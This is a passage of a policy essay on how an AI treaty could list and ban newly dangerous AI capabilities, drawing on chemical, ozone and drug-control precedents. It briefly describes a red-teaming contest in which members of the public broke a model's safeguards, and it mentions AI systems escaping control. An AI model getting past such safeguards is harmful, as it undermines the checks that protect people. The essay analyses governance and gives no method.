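| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Ten examples of uses and behaviours | Not stated | Scientists and diplomats for the first list; silent on later changes | Not stated | Parties to a future treaty | Not stated |
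| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Computing power, chips and research | Technical body; parties and researchers can make requests | Technical body; Council for amendments | Technical changes face a veto; amendments need Council consensus | All | Yes, for anything that materially advances toward superintelligence |
| Finke, 2026 | Computing power | Silent on additions; a new organisation proposes terms for relaxing limits | Silent on additions | Silent on additions; parties must agree to relax limits | Signatories | Not stated |

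Only Scher and colleagues answer every question. Miotti names an expert body to make changes, as do Scholefield and colleagues, but neither proposal explains how that body would settle a dispute. Settling disputes was a large part of the work in Kigali and The Hague, where experts could assess a proposal but governments had to accept it.

The catch-all clauses also differ in scope. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes can stop a system for a danger that nobody listed, but only if its training exceeded the threshold. Miotti's clause has no such limit and would apply to a small system if it were dangerous enough. The clause in the superintelligence draft covers any route to superintelligence, but not every serious harm. A developer that stayed within the limits on training and research might break no rule in that draft even if its AI system helped a terrorist group make a weapon.

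### Broad wording or a precise list

Negotiators could write the main text broadly and put the technical details in an annex. The main text might forbid AI systems that substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the annex would set out the tests, scores and computing thresholds for applying the ban. If a new danger of this kind appeared, the ban would already cover it and the parties would need to update only the annex. If the agreement instead banned a closed list of precise items, anything not on the list would stay legal until the parties added it.

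A closed list that names attacks on power grids and banks would not cover an AI system that can shut down a country's hospital booking network without human help. The Beijing wording might cover it, since cancelled operations could count as harm equivalent to serious financial loss. But the developer could dispute that, and a government that wanted to protect the company might agree with the developer.

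The best argument for broad wording is that nobody knows what will need to go on the list. Scholefield and colleagues point out that testers cannot anticipate every way AI could cause harm or every ability that would make it possible. Developers could also evade a precise list by training a system to score just below the limit on a named test, much as chemists alter a banned drug to make a legal one.

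Broad wording may also be easier to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues summarise a proposal by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. Governments can accept firm duties where the science and politics are settled, and looser ones elsewhere.

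Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent disputes over what a phrase means. The United States and China would each suspect the other of applying a vague ban more strictly to other countries than to itself. Inspectors can check compliance with a numerical limit, and companies can tell whether a project is legal before spending money on it.

The general-purpose criterion is less useful for AI than for nerve agents, which people have few innocent reasons to make in quantity. Most developers of powerful general AI systems have a lawful purpose, and the same system may help one user design a vaccine and another a weapon. A broad AI ban would therefore have to refer to abilities or likely harm, which are harder to judge than purpose. Finke adds that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict, and that nobody has yet defined levels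 of ability in a way that determined developers could not get around.

A precisely worded list may still fail to describe the real danger. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the first thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. An entry that relied on a test of ability could ban many harmless systems. According to the researcher Luca Righetti, whom they cite, a system that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

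Negotiators could also set a threshold too low. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it worried about misuse such as fake news and phishing. People have since used more capable systems for both, but those systems also have many lawful uses. If a treaty had banned every system more capable than GPT-2, governments would soon have needed a way to raise the threshold.

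The most promising design combines a broad ban with precise rules for when a violation is presumed. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids developing superintelligence by any means, and treats unauthorised training above set limits as an attempt to do so. Inspectors can therefore act on such training without proving what the developer intended. A developer who stays below the limits can still break the general ban. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention help inspectors in a similar way.

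The same draft also limits training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to methods that the technical body has approved, so a new method is forbidden until the body adds it to the list. Unlike a list of bans, this prevents the use of a dangerous new method before anyone has reviewed it, but it also makes every harmless improvement wait for approval. That delay is reasonable for a small number of very large projects, but it would be a very heavy burden on ordinary software development.

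### Would states sign a list that others can lengthen?

If an agreement combines broad wording with an adjustable annex, governments must sign it without knowing exactly what they will have to give up. An addition to an AI agreement could end a product worth billions or take away a military advantage. Finke expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in most fields, and therefore to want a way out. He argues that they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control.

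Finke applies this to a proposed council of experts that would decide when to relax an agreement. Governments might be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, and would see the council's rulings as a limit on their sovereignty. His argument is even stronger for additions, because a new ban takes away something a country was free to do, while relaxing a ban too slowly only keeps an existing restriction in place.

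The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have already accepted a schedule of chemicals that other parties can lengthen over their objections. But adding Novichok agents to it threatened no industry. Restrictions on valuable AI systems would be more like the controls on HFCs, which each party to the Montreal Protocol was free to refuse.

Scher and colleagues address the objection by giving a veto to the countries they consider indispensable. Neither the United States nor China could add to the list without the other's consent. But each could also block an addition that threatened its own lead, as a few governments have kept white asbestos off the Rotterdam Convention's list. The Director-General could use emergency powers to get around a veto, but only for 30 days.

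This design makes the objection stronger for every other country. France or India would have to follow amendments it could not vote on, unless it gained a seat on the Council. It could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them unusable. Even then, other countries could use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

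Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Recent speeches suggest more resistance than they expect. At the General Assembly, Emmanuel Macron called for every region to develop its own computing power and AI models and to be able to examine the systems it uses. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

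Protocols would give each government more control, since it could decide separately whether to join each one. Villalobos and Maas suggest listing the likely protocols in the original treaty, with dates for negotiating them, so that governments know roughly what to expect. But protocols would also allow the free riding that troubled Helfer. A country that refused a protocol could continue the restricted work while its rivals stopped, and might overtake them.

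Finke's agreement would last five years and let parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Negotiators could also set a time limit on each new restriction, so that it lapses unless the parties renew it. A government would then risk less by accepting an addition that might turn out to be a mistake. But Finke warns that under any fixed term, developers who expect a ban to end could spend the intervening years preparing to race ahead.

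How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Finke assumes the signatories would fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when many accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found intolerable. That assumption is plausible for governments that have already decided to limit AI, but the American government has not made that decision.

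Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and sketch a possible path to the treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration renouncing certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would not begin negotiating binding limits on training and research, or the rules for changing those limits, until the third of six stages.

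## Could the treaty procedures keep up with newly dangerous AI capabilities?

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 testers find that a new AI system can take over the controls of a water-treatment plant without human help. Governments already have an AI treaty with a list of prohibited capabilities, and they copied its rules for additions from Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One government proposes adding this capability the same day. If every stage takes the full time allowed and nobody objects, the Council recommends the addition on 1 April, the objection period ends on 30 June and the ban becomes binding on 27 December. The whole process takes 360 days (90 + 90 + 180).

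An objection would send the proposal to the next Conference. The joint proposal on Novichok agents faced an objection and took effect 600 days after submission. On that timetable, the ban on the new capability would take effect on 23 August 2028.

AI becomes much cheaper in that time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the fall over *d* days is:

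13^(d ÷ 365)

| Procedure | Days | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Article XV with no objection | 360 | 12.5-fold |
| Article XV with an objection, as for Novichok agents | 600 | 68-fold |
| Kigali Amendment, from adoption to entry into force | 808 | About 290-fold |

If one use of the capability cost $10,000 on the day of the proposal, it would cost about $800 when an uncontested ban took effect and about $150 after 600 days.

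The Kigali row leaves out the seven years of negotiation before adoption. Counting those years, HFC controls took about twice as long to enter into force as the kind of AI system that Roodman and Bye measured has been on sale. Most developing countries will not have to make their first cut until 2029. That timetable suits refrigerators, which people replace every decade or two, better than it suits AI.

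### What the price figures leave out

The calculation measures how much cheaper AI gets while a procedure runs, not how much more dangerous it gets. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Someone who wants to poison a city's water also needs a target with weak security, and perhaps knowledge that no AI system has. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

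Estimates of the rate also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, the cost would fall almost sevenfold in 600 days.

For a new capability, the 13-fold average is probably too low. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when an AI system first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows evenly in between, the cost falls at least 30-fold in 360 days and well over 100-fold in 600. Part of the early drop may come from companies charging a premium until competitors catch up, but a criminal buying access benefits from the lower price either way.

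The time others take to build something similar may be a better measure than price, which matters only if the capability is for sale. A developer might keep the system private or block dangerous requests. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced systems. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces. By these figures, an uncontested ban would take effect after a second country had the capability, and at about the time people could run it at home. Both figures describe general performance, so a particular dangerous skill could spread more slowly.

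The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a change to take effect in less than the 360 days. The Council can make its recommendation early and can also recommend a wait shorter than 180 days before the change takes effect. Only the 90-day objection period is fixed. If the Council met at once and recommended a very short wait, an uncontested ban could take effect in little more than three months, during which the cost would roughly halve at the average rate.

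Objections are a more serious problem, because one party can delay a ban until the next Conference. A ban on a valuable AI capability would be much more likely to meet an objection than a ban on most chemicals. The procedure also cannot start until somebody makes a proposal, which took seven months after the Salisbury poisoning.

Finke suggests putting limits in force first and deciding later when to relax them. He argues that the Vienna Convention of 1985 could begin with research and no binding limits because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. Under his approach, delay would cost companies money instead of leaving a new danger unregulated. But governments would have to accept broad limits before they knew which systems were dangerous, and they are even less likely to do that than to accept a long list.

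### Identifying a capability

A chemist can establish that two samples contain the same compound, but testers have to infer what an AI system can do from its performance on the tasks they thought to set. Better instructions, extra software or a little more training may reveal an ability the first tests missed. For this reason, Scher and colleagues settled for limits on computing power, although they would have preferred to limit capabilities.

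Finke describes an experiment in which well-rewarded testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful content out of a protected AI system. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The experiment tested the system's safeguards rather than its abilities, but in either kind of test, a negative result may only mean that the testers lacked time or ingenuity.

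The contrast with chemicals is only partial. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its effects, and the family entries adopted in 2019 cover hundreds of billions of compounds that nobody has made. An AI treaty could likewise define a capability by its effects and accept evidence such as tests, incidents and the developer's records.

This answers the objection as it applies to writing the list, but it does not help an inspector decide whether a particular AI system falls under an entry. A laboratory can usually settle that question for a chemical by measurement, but two competent teams may disagree about an AI system, and the developer will prefer the team that concluded it was not covered.

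### Capabilities with good and bad uses

An AI system that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. A developer may not be able to remove this skill without making the system worse at ordinary programming. Governments did not face this problem with Novichok agents, which have no known peaceful use.

A treaty could deal with this by restricting access to a capability instead of banning it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which arms-exporting countries coordinate export controls, covers radio equipment and lasers as well as tanks and missiles (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Its members agree on which goods need controls, and each government decides which sales to license. In the invented case, the developer might have to stop ordinary customers from using the system to attack water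 plants, while letting the plants' own security staff use it to look for weaknesses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has exceptions of this kind for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

Licensing works only while the developer controls who can use the system. Once it publishes the weights, it no longer does.

### Models that are already public

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. People who have downloaded the weights can copy them, run the model offline and train away many of its safeguards. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that without government action developers will probably release highly capable models openly, and that this would greatly increase the risk from malicious users.

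Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not undo such releases. By their count, developers had by mid-2025 trained 50 to 100 models above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Even that limit would be hard to enforce against a patient group. The draft does not require monitoring of clusters with up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so it would reach the 10²³ limit in about ten weeks and 10²⁴ in almost two years. The rule would therefore slow the improvement of public models, but people could still use every ability the models already had.

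HFCs pose a milder version of the problem. The Kigali Amendment limits new production and consumption but does not require anyone to remove the gas from a working refrigerator. However, refrigerators wear out and each new one needs more gas, whereas anyone can copy an AI model at almost no cost.

An old model may become less dangerous if defenders have better ones. For example, if engineers use newer models to fix the software that runs water plants, a published model from 2027 may no longer find flaws to exploit there. This defense is plausible against hacking, because a software fix can reach every user quickly. Barnett and Scher doubt that it works against biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against.

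A ban imposed after a model's release would still make it harder for casual users to obtain, because lawful companies would stop offering it and large websites would stop hosting it. But a determined attacker would need only one copy. So for the most dangerous capabilities, governments have to test a system and decide about it before the developer publishes the weights, and 360 days is a long time to ask a company to wait.

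### Companies with nothing to sell instead

Chemical companies could support the HFC phase-down because they expected to sell the replacements. An AI developer has no obvious replacement to sell, and the capability that worries governments may be the main reason customers pay for its system.

Some developers say they would accept limits. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make, but there is a commercial reason to take them seriously. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a rule that binds them all removes much of that disadvantage. Kigali's ban on trade with non-members protects companies in member countries in a similar way.

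Governments without leading AI companies would need a different reason to join. Wasil and colleagues point out that the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, helps with nuclear power. An AI treaty could offer access to safe applications, as the Multilateral Fund offered money for new refrigerants. This access would be worth most to countries with little AI of their own and least to the United States and China, whose restraint matters most.

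### Warnings that help attackers

Western governments feared that listing Novichok agents would teach others to make them. Adding an AI capability to a public list could also attract attention, because it would confirm that the capability exists and might point thieves to the company whose model has it.

Publishing a description of a banned AI capability is probably less dangerous than publishing the structure of a banned nerve agent. The structure is a large part of what a chemist needs to know, but the words "can take over a water plant" do not help anyone build an AI system that does it. The detailed tests and the methods that succeeded are more sensitive, so negotiators could keep them in a confidential annex and publish only a general description. Scher and colleagues note that the START treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals, included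 a classified agreement on exchanging data about the locations of weapons.

Two governments can keep tests secret more easily than 190 can. But secrecy weakens consent, because a country without access to the tests would have to trust those that had seen them. Russia doubted that one of the chemicals in the joint Novichok proposal existed. Such doubts would be harder to answer if the evidence about an AI system were secret.

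### Evidence held by the companies

Governments usually learn about a dangerous drug without help from its makers. American police laboratories had recorded 16,614 findings of bromazolam, an illegal sedative, by February 2026, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). An AI system that a company uses only internally leaves no comparable evidence for outsiders to find. The company runs the tests and keeps the results, and it loses money if governments act on them.

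*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* proposes borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's system of declarations. Governments would register AI chips and declare data centres to a body like the OPCW. This would reveal who could train a powerful system, but not what the system could do once trained. Scher and colleagues go further, proposing that developers hand over training code and give inspectors access to the data before any run above 10²² FLOP.

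Companies would resist, citing trade secrecy, and governments might support them. Wasil and colleagues say the United States rejected inspections for the biological weapons treaty in 2001 partly because it was concerned about proprietary information. They also note that defectors revealed Biopreparat, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, and that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. An AI treaty would probably depend on whistleblowers too, and would need to protect them, since outsiders may learn of a dangerous test result only if an employee reports it.

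### Temporary listing

Emergency powers are the most direct way to save time. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can place an unlisted substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, for two years if necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It can add a third year while it considers a permanent listing. According to *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025), a Federal Register notice about bromazolam, DEA must give 30 days' notice but has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the history of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health.

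But bromazolam was a slow case. The UN's drugs commission voted to control it on 19 March 2024. DEA wrote to the health department on 14 June, and the department replied two weeks later that it had no objection. A year after its first letter, DEA asked again. It published its notice in December 2025 and issued the order on 16 March 2026, 640 days after the first letter. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had listed Novichok agents in 600 days, despite a Russian objection. By the time of the order, DEA knew of 259 overdose cases involving bromazolam, 201 of them fatal, though most of the 259 also involved fentanyl.

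DEA can move faster. In 2025, according to the agency, it listed two nitazene opioids 156 days after the UN vote. An emergency power removes the legal obstacles to quick action, but officials still have to use it.

It also concentrates authority in one agency, which decides on limited evidence and has to choose the strictest schedule even if a milder one would be enough. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises American statutes, courts cannot review the temporary order. The order can also last several years. In December 2025, DEA (2025) extended an emergency listing it had made two years earlier.

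Scher and colleagues would give their Director-General a similar power for only 30 days. That may be enough if only the United States and China have to confirm the change. In a treaty with 190 parties, a temporary ban would need to last at least as long as the procedure for making it permanent, and the fastest version of Article XV takes a little over 90 days. Six months would allow some time for scientific review. A longer period would give the experts more time, but governments would be less willing to give an international official that much power over their companies.

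### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger imposes a restriction based on a test result, without a separate decision. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law, bans any food or colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It applies even if the risk to people is low or absent, as DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains.

The clause led the US Food and Drug Administration to ban a food dye, Red No. 3, in January 2025. According to FDA (2025), high doses of the dye had caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans. The agency acted because the law required it to, yet for decades the clause had not led to a ban. Nestle (2025), in *RIP FD&C Red No. 3*, recalls that the evidence was some 30 years old and that the agency had considered the matter a low priority. The ban came in response to a 2022 petition.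 Companies have until 2027 to remove the dye from food and until 2028 to remove it from medicines.

The European Union has a similar rule for cosmetics. If officials classify a substance as a category 1 hazard to fertility, its use in cosmetics becomes illegal unless they grant an exemption. This happened in September 2025 to TPO, an ingredient of gel nail polish (European Commission, 2025). EOF (2025), the Greek medicines regulator, acknowledges that EU scientists had judged TPO safe in 2015 at up to 5 per cent in some professional nail gels. That judgement did not stop the ban, because the later classification was stricter. The ban followed automatically from the classification, but officials had to classify TPO first. By the dates in CosmeticOBS's *TPO, a ban that is not clear to everyone*, five years passed between the first consultation and the ban.

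An AI treaty might restrict any system as soon as it scores above a certain level on a hacking test, so that no government could block the restriction by objecting. But companies and governments would then argue about the test, and any mistakes in it would carry over into the law. This happened with the food dye Red No. 3, where tests on male rats were a poor guide to the risk for people.

Developers could also game the trigger. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the letter of any condition for relaxing an agreement, regardless of its purpose. They would have the same incentive to avoid setting off a trigger, for example by not running the test. He also warns that someone who wanted to keep an agreement in force might deliberately cause AI incidents. Similarly, a rival might try to set off a trigger with a misleading test.

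Independent testing would reduce both kinds of abuse. Making the trigger lead to a short pause rather than a lasting ban would also help, because a false alarm would then delay a company by weeks instead of making it lose its product. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar provision. If monitoring of a training run reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can pause the run until it considers it safe to continue.

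### A scientific body that can propose

Emergency powers and triggers don't help if nobody starts the procedure. The OPCW's scientific advisers had to wait for a government to act on their 2018 advice about new nerve agents, whereas the World Health Organization can send its recommendations on drugs directly to the commission that decides on them.

An AI body with the same right could submit a proposal on the day it confirmed a dangerous result. Governments would still make the decision, so they would give up little, but the body could not overcome determined opposition. Experts have recommended action on white asbestos for 20 years, for example, without success.

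The body would also need people who understand the newest systems, most of whom work for the companies that build them. Wasil and colleagues doubt that a purely policing role would attract these people and suggest also giving such an institution a more positive mission. Recruiting from the companies would bring in current knowledge but risk conflicts of interest. If the experts depended on the companies for access to their systems, they might also become reluctant to propose additions that the companies would oppose.

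### Delegating the technical annex

States could go further and let a smaller body change the technical details. The European Commission has this kind of power over the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, though Parliament or the Council can block a change.

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what can happen without delegation. Its members must unanimously approve every change to their control lists. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates, Wasil and colleagues report, and other governments have introduced some export controls outside the arrangement. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and adopting one would require Russia's consent.

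A body of two would avoid that kind of gridlock. Under the START treaties, a joint commission of American and Soviet, later Russian, officials could hold special sessions at either side's request. But a two-member body stops working when its members fall out. Russia halted inspections under the last of these treaties in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The IAEA's 35-member board is a compromise. Thirteen members come from countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the other 22, taking geographic balance into account.

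The main drawback of delegation is that states give up some of their power to consent to changes, and calling a change "technical" does not reduce that loss. Cutting a training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would change only one number, but it might end a company's most important project. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by allowing the simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes to most of its annexes, but not for changes to the rules on challenge inspections, which states considered too sensitive to change without a full amendment. An AI treaty could similarly delegate changes to test methods and numerical thresholds, and leave inspection powers and wholly new kinds of ban to the parties.

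### Listing by family

An entry that covers a whole family of items can make a later addition unnecessary, whereas every other remedy only speeds it up. DEA's recent orders show the trouble with listing items by name. In July 2023 it temporarily listed five "designer" benzodiazepines, sedatives sold as alternatives to prescription drugs. The list did not include bromazolam, which has similar effects and which laboratories had already been finding in overdose cases, so bromazolam needed its own order almost three years later. In October 2025, DEA (2025) put seven related opioids into a single order, which saved time but covered only those seven.

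A ban on all benzodiazepines would have covered bromazolam immediately. It would also have covered alprazolam and midazolam, which doctors prescribe every day, so the authorities would have needed an exception for approved medicines. Most AI capabilities also have good uses, which makes them more like benzodiazepines than Novichok agents.

If the invented treaty had already banned AI systems that can take over the controls of essential services without human help, no government would have needed to propose anything on 1 January 2027. The ban would have covered water plants, power stations and hospitals. It would have needed an exception for engineers who test their own equipment, and the developer could still have argued that its system did not meet the description. Governments would then have had to wait for a technical dispute to be settled, which might take weeks or months, instead of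 for a recommendation, an objection period and a Conference. But they would also have accepted in advance that others might apply the ban to systems they had never considered when they signed.
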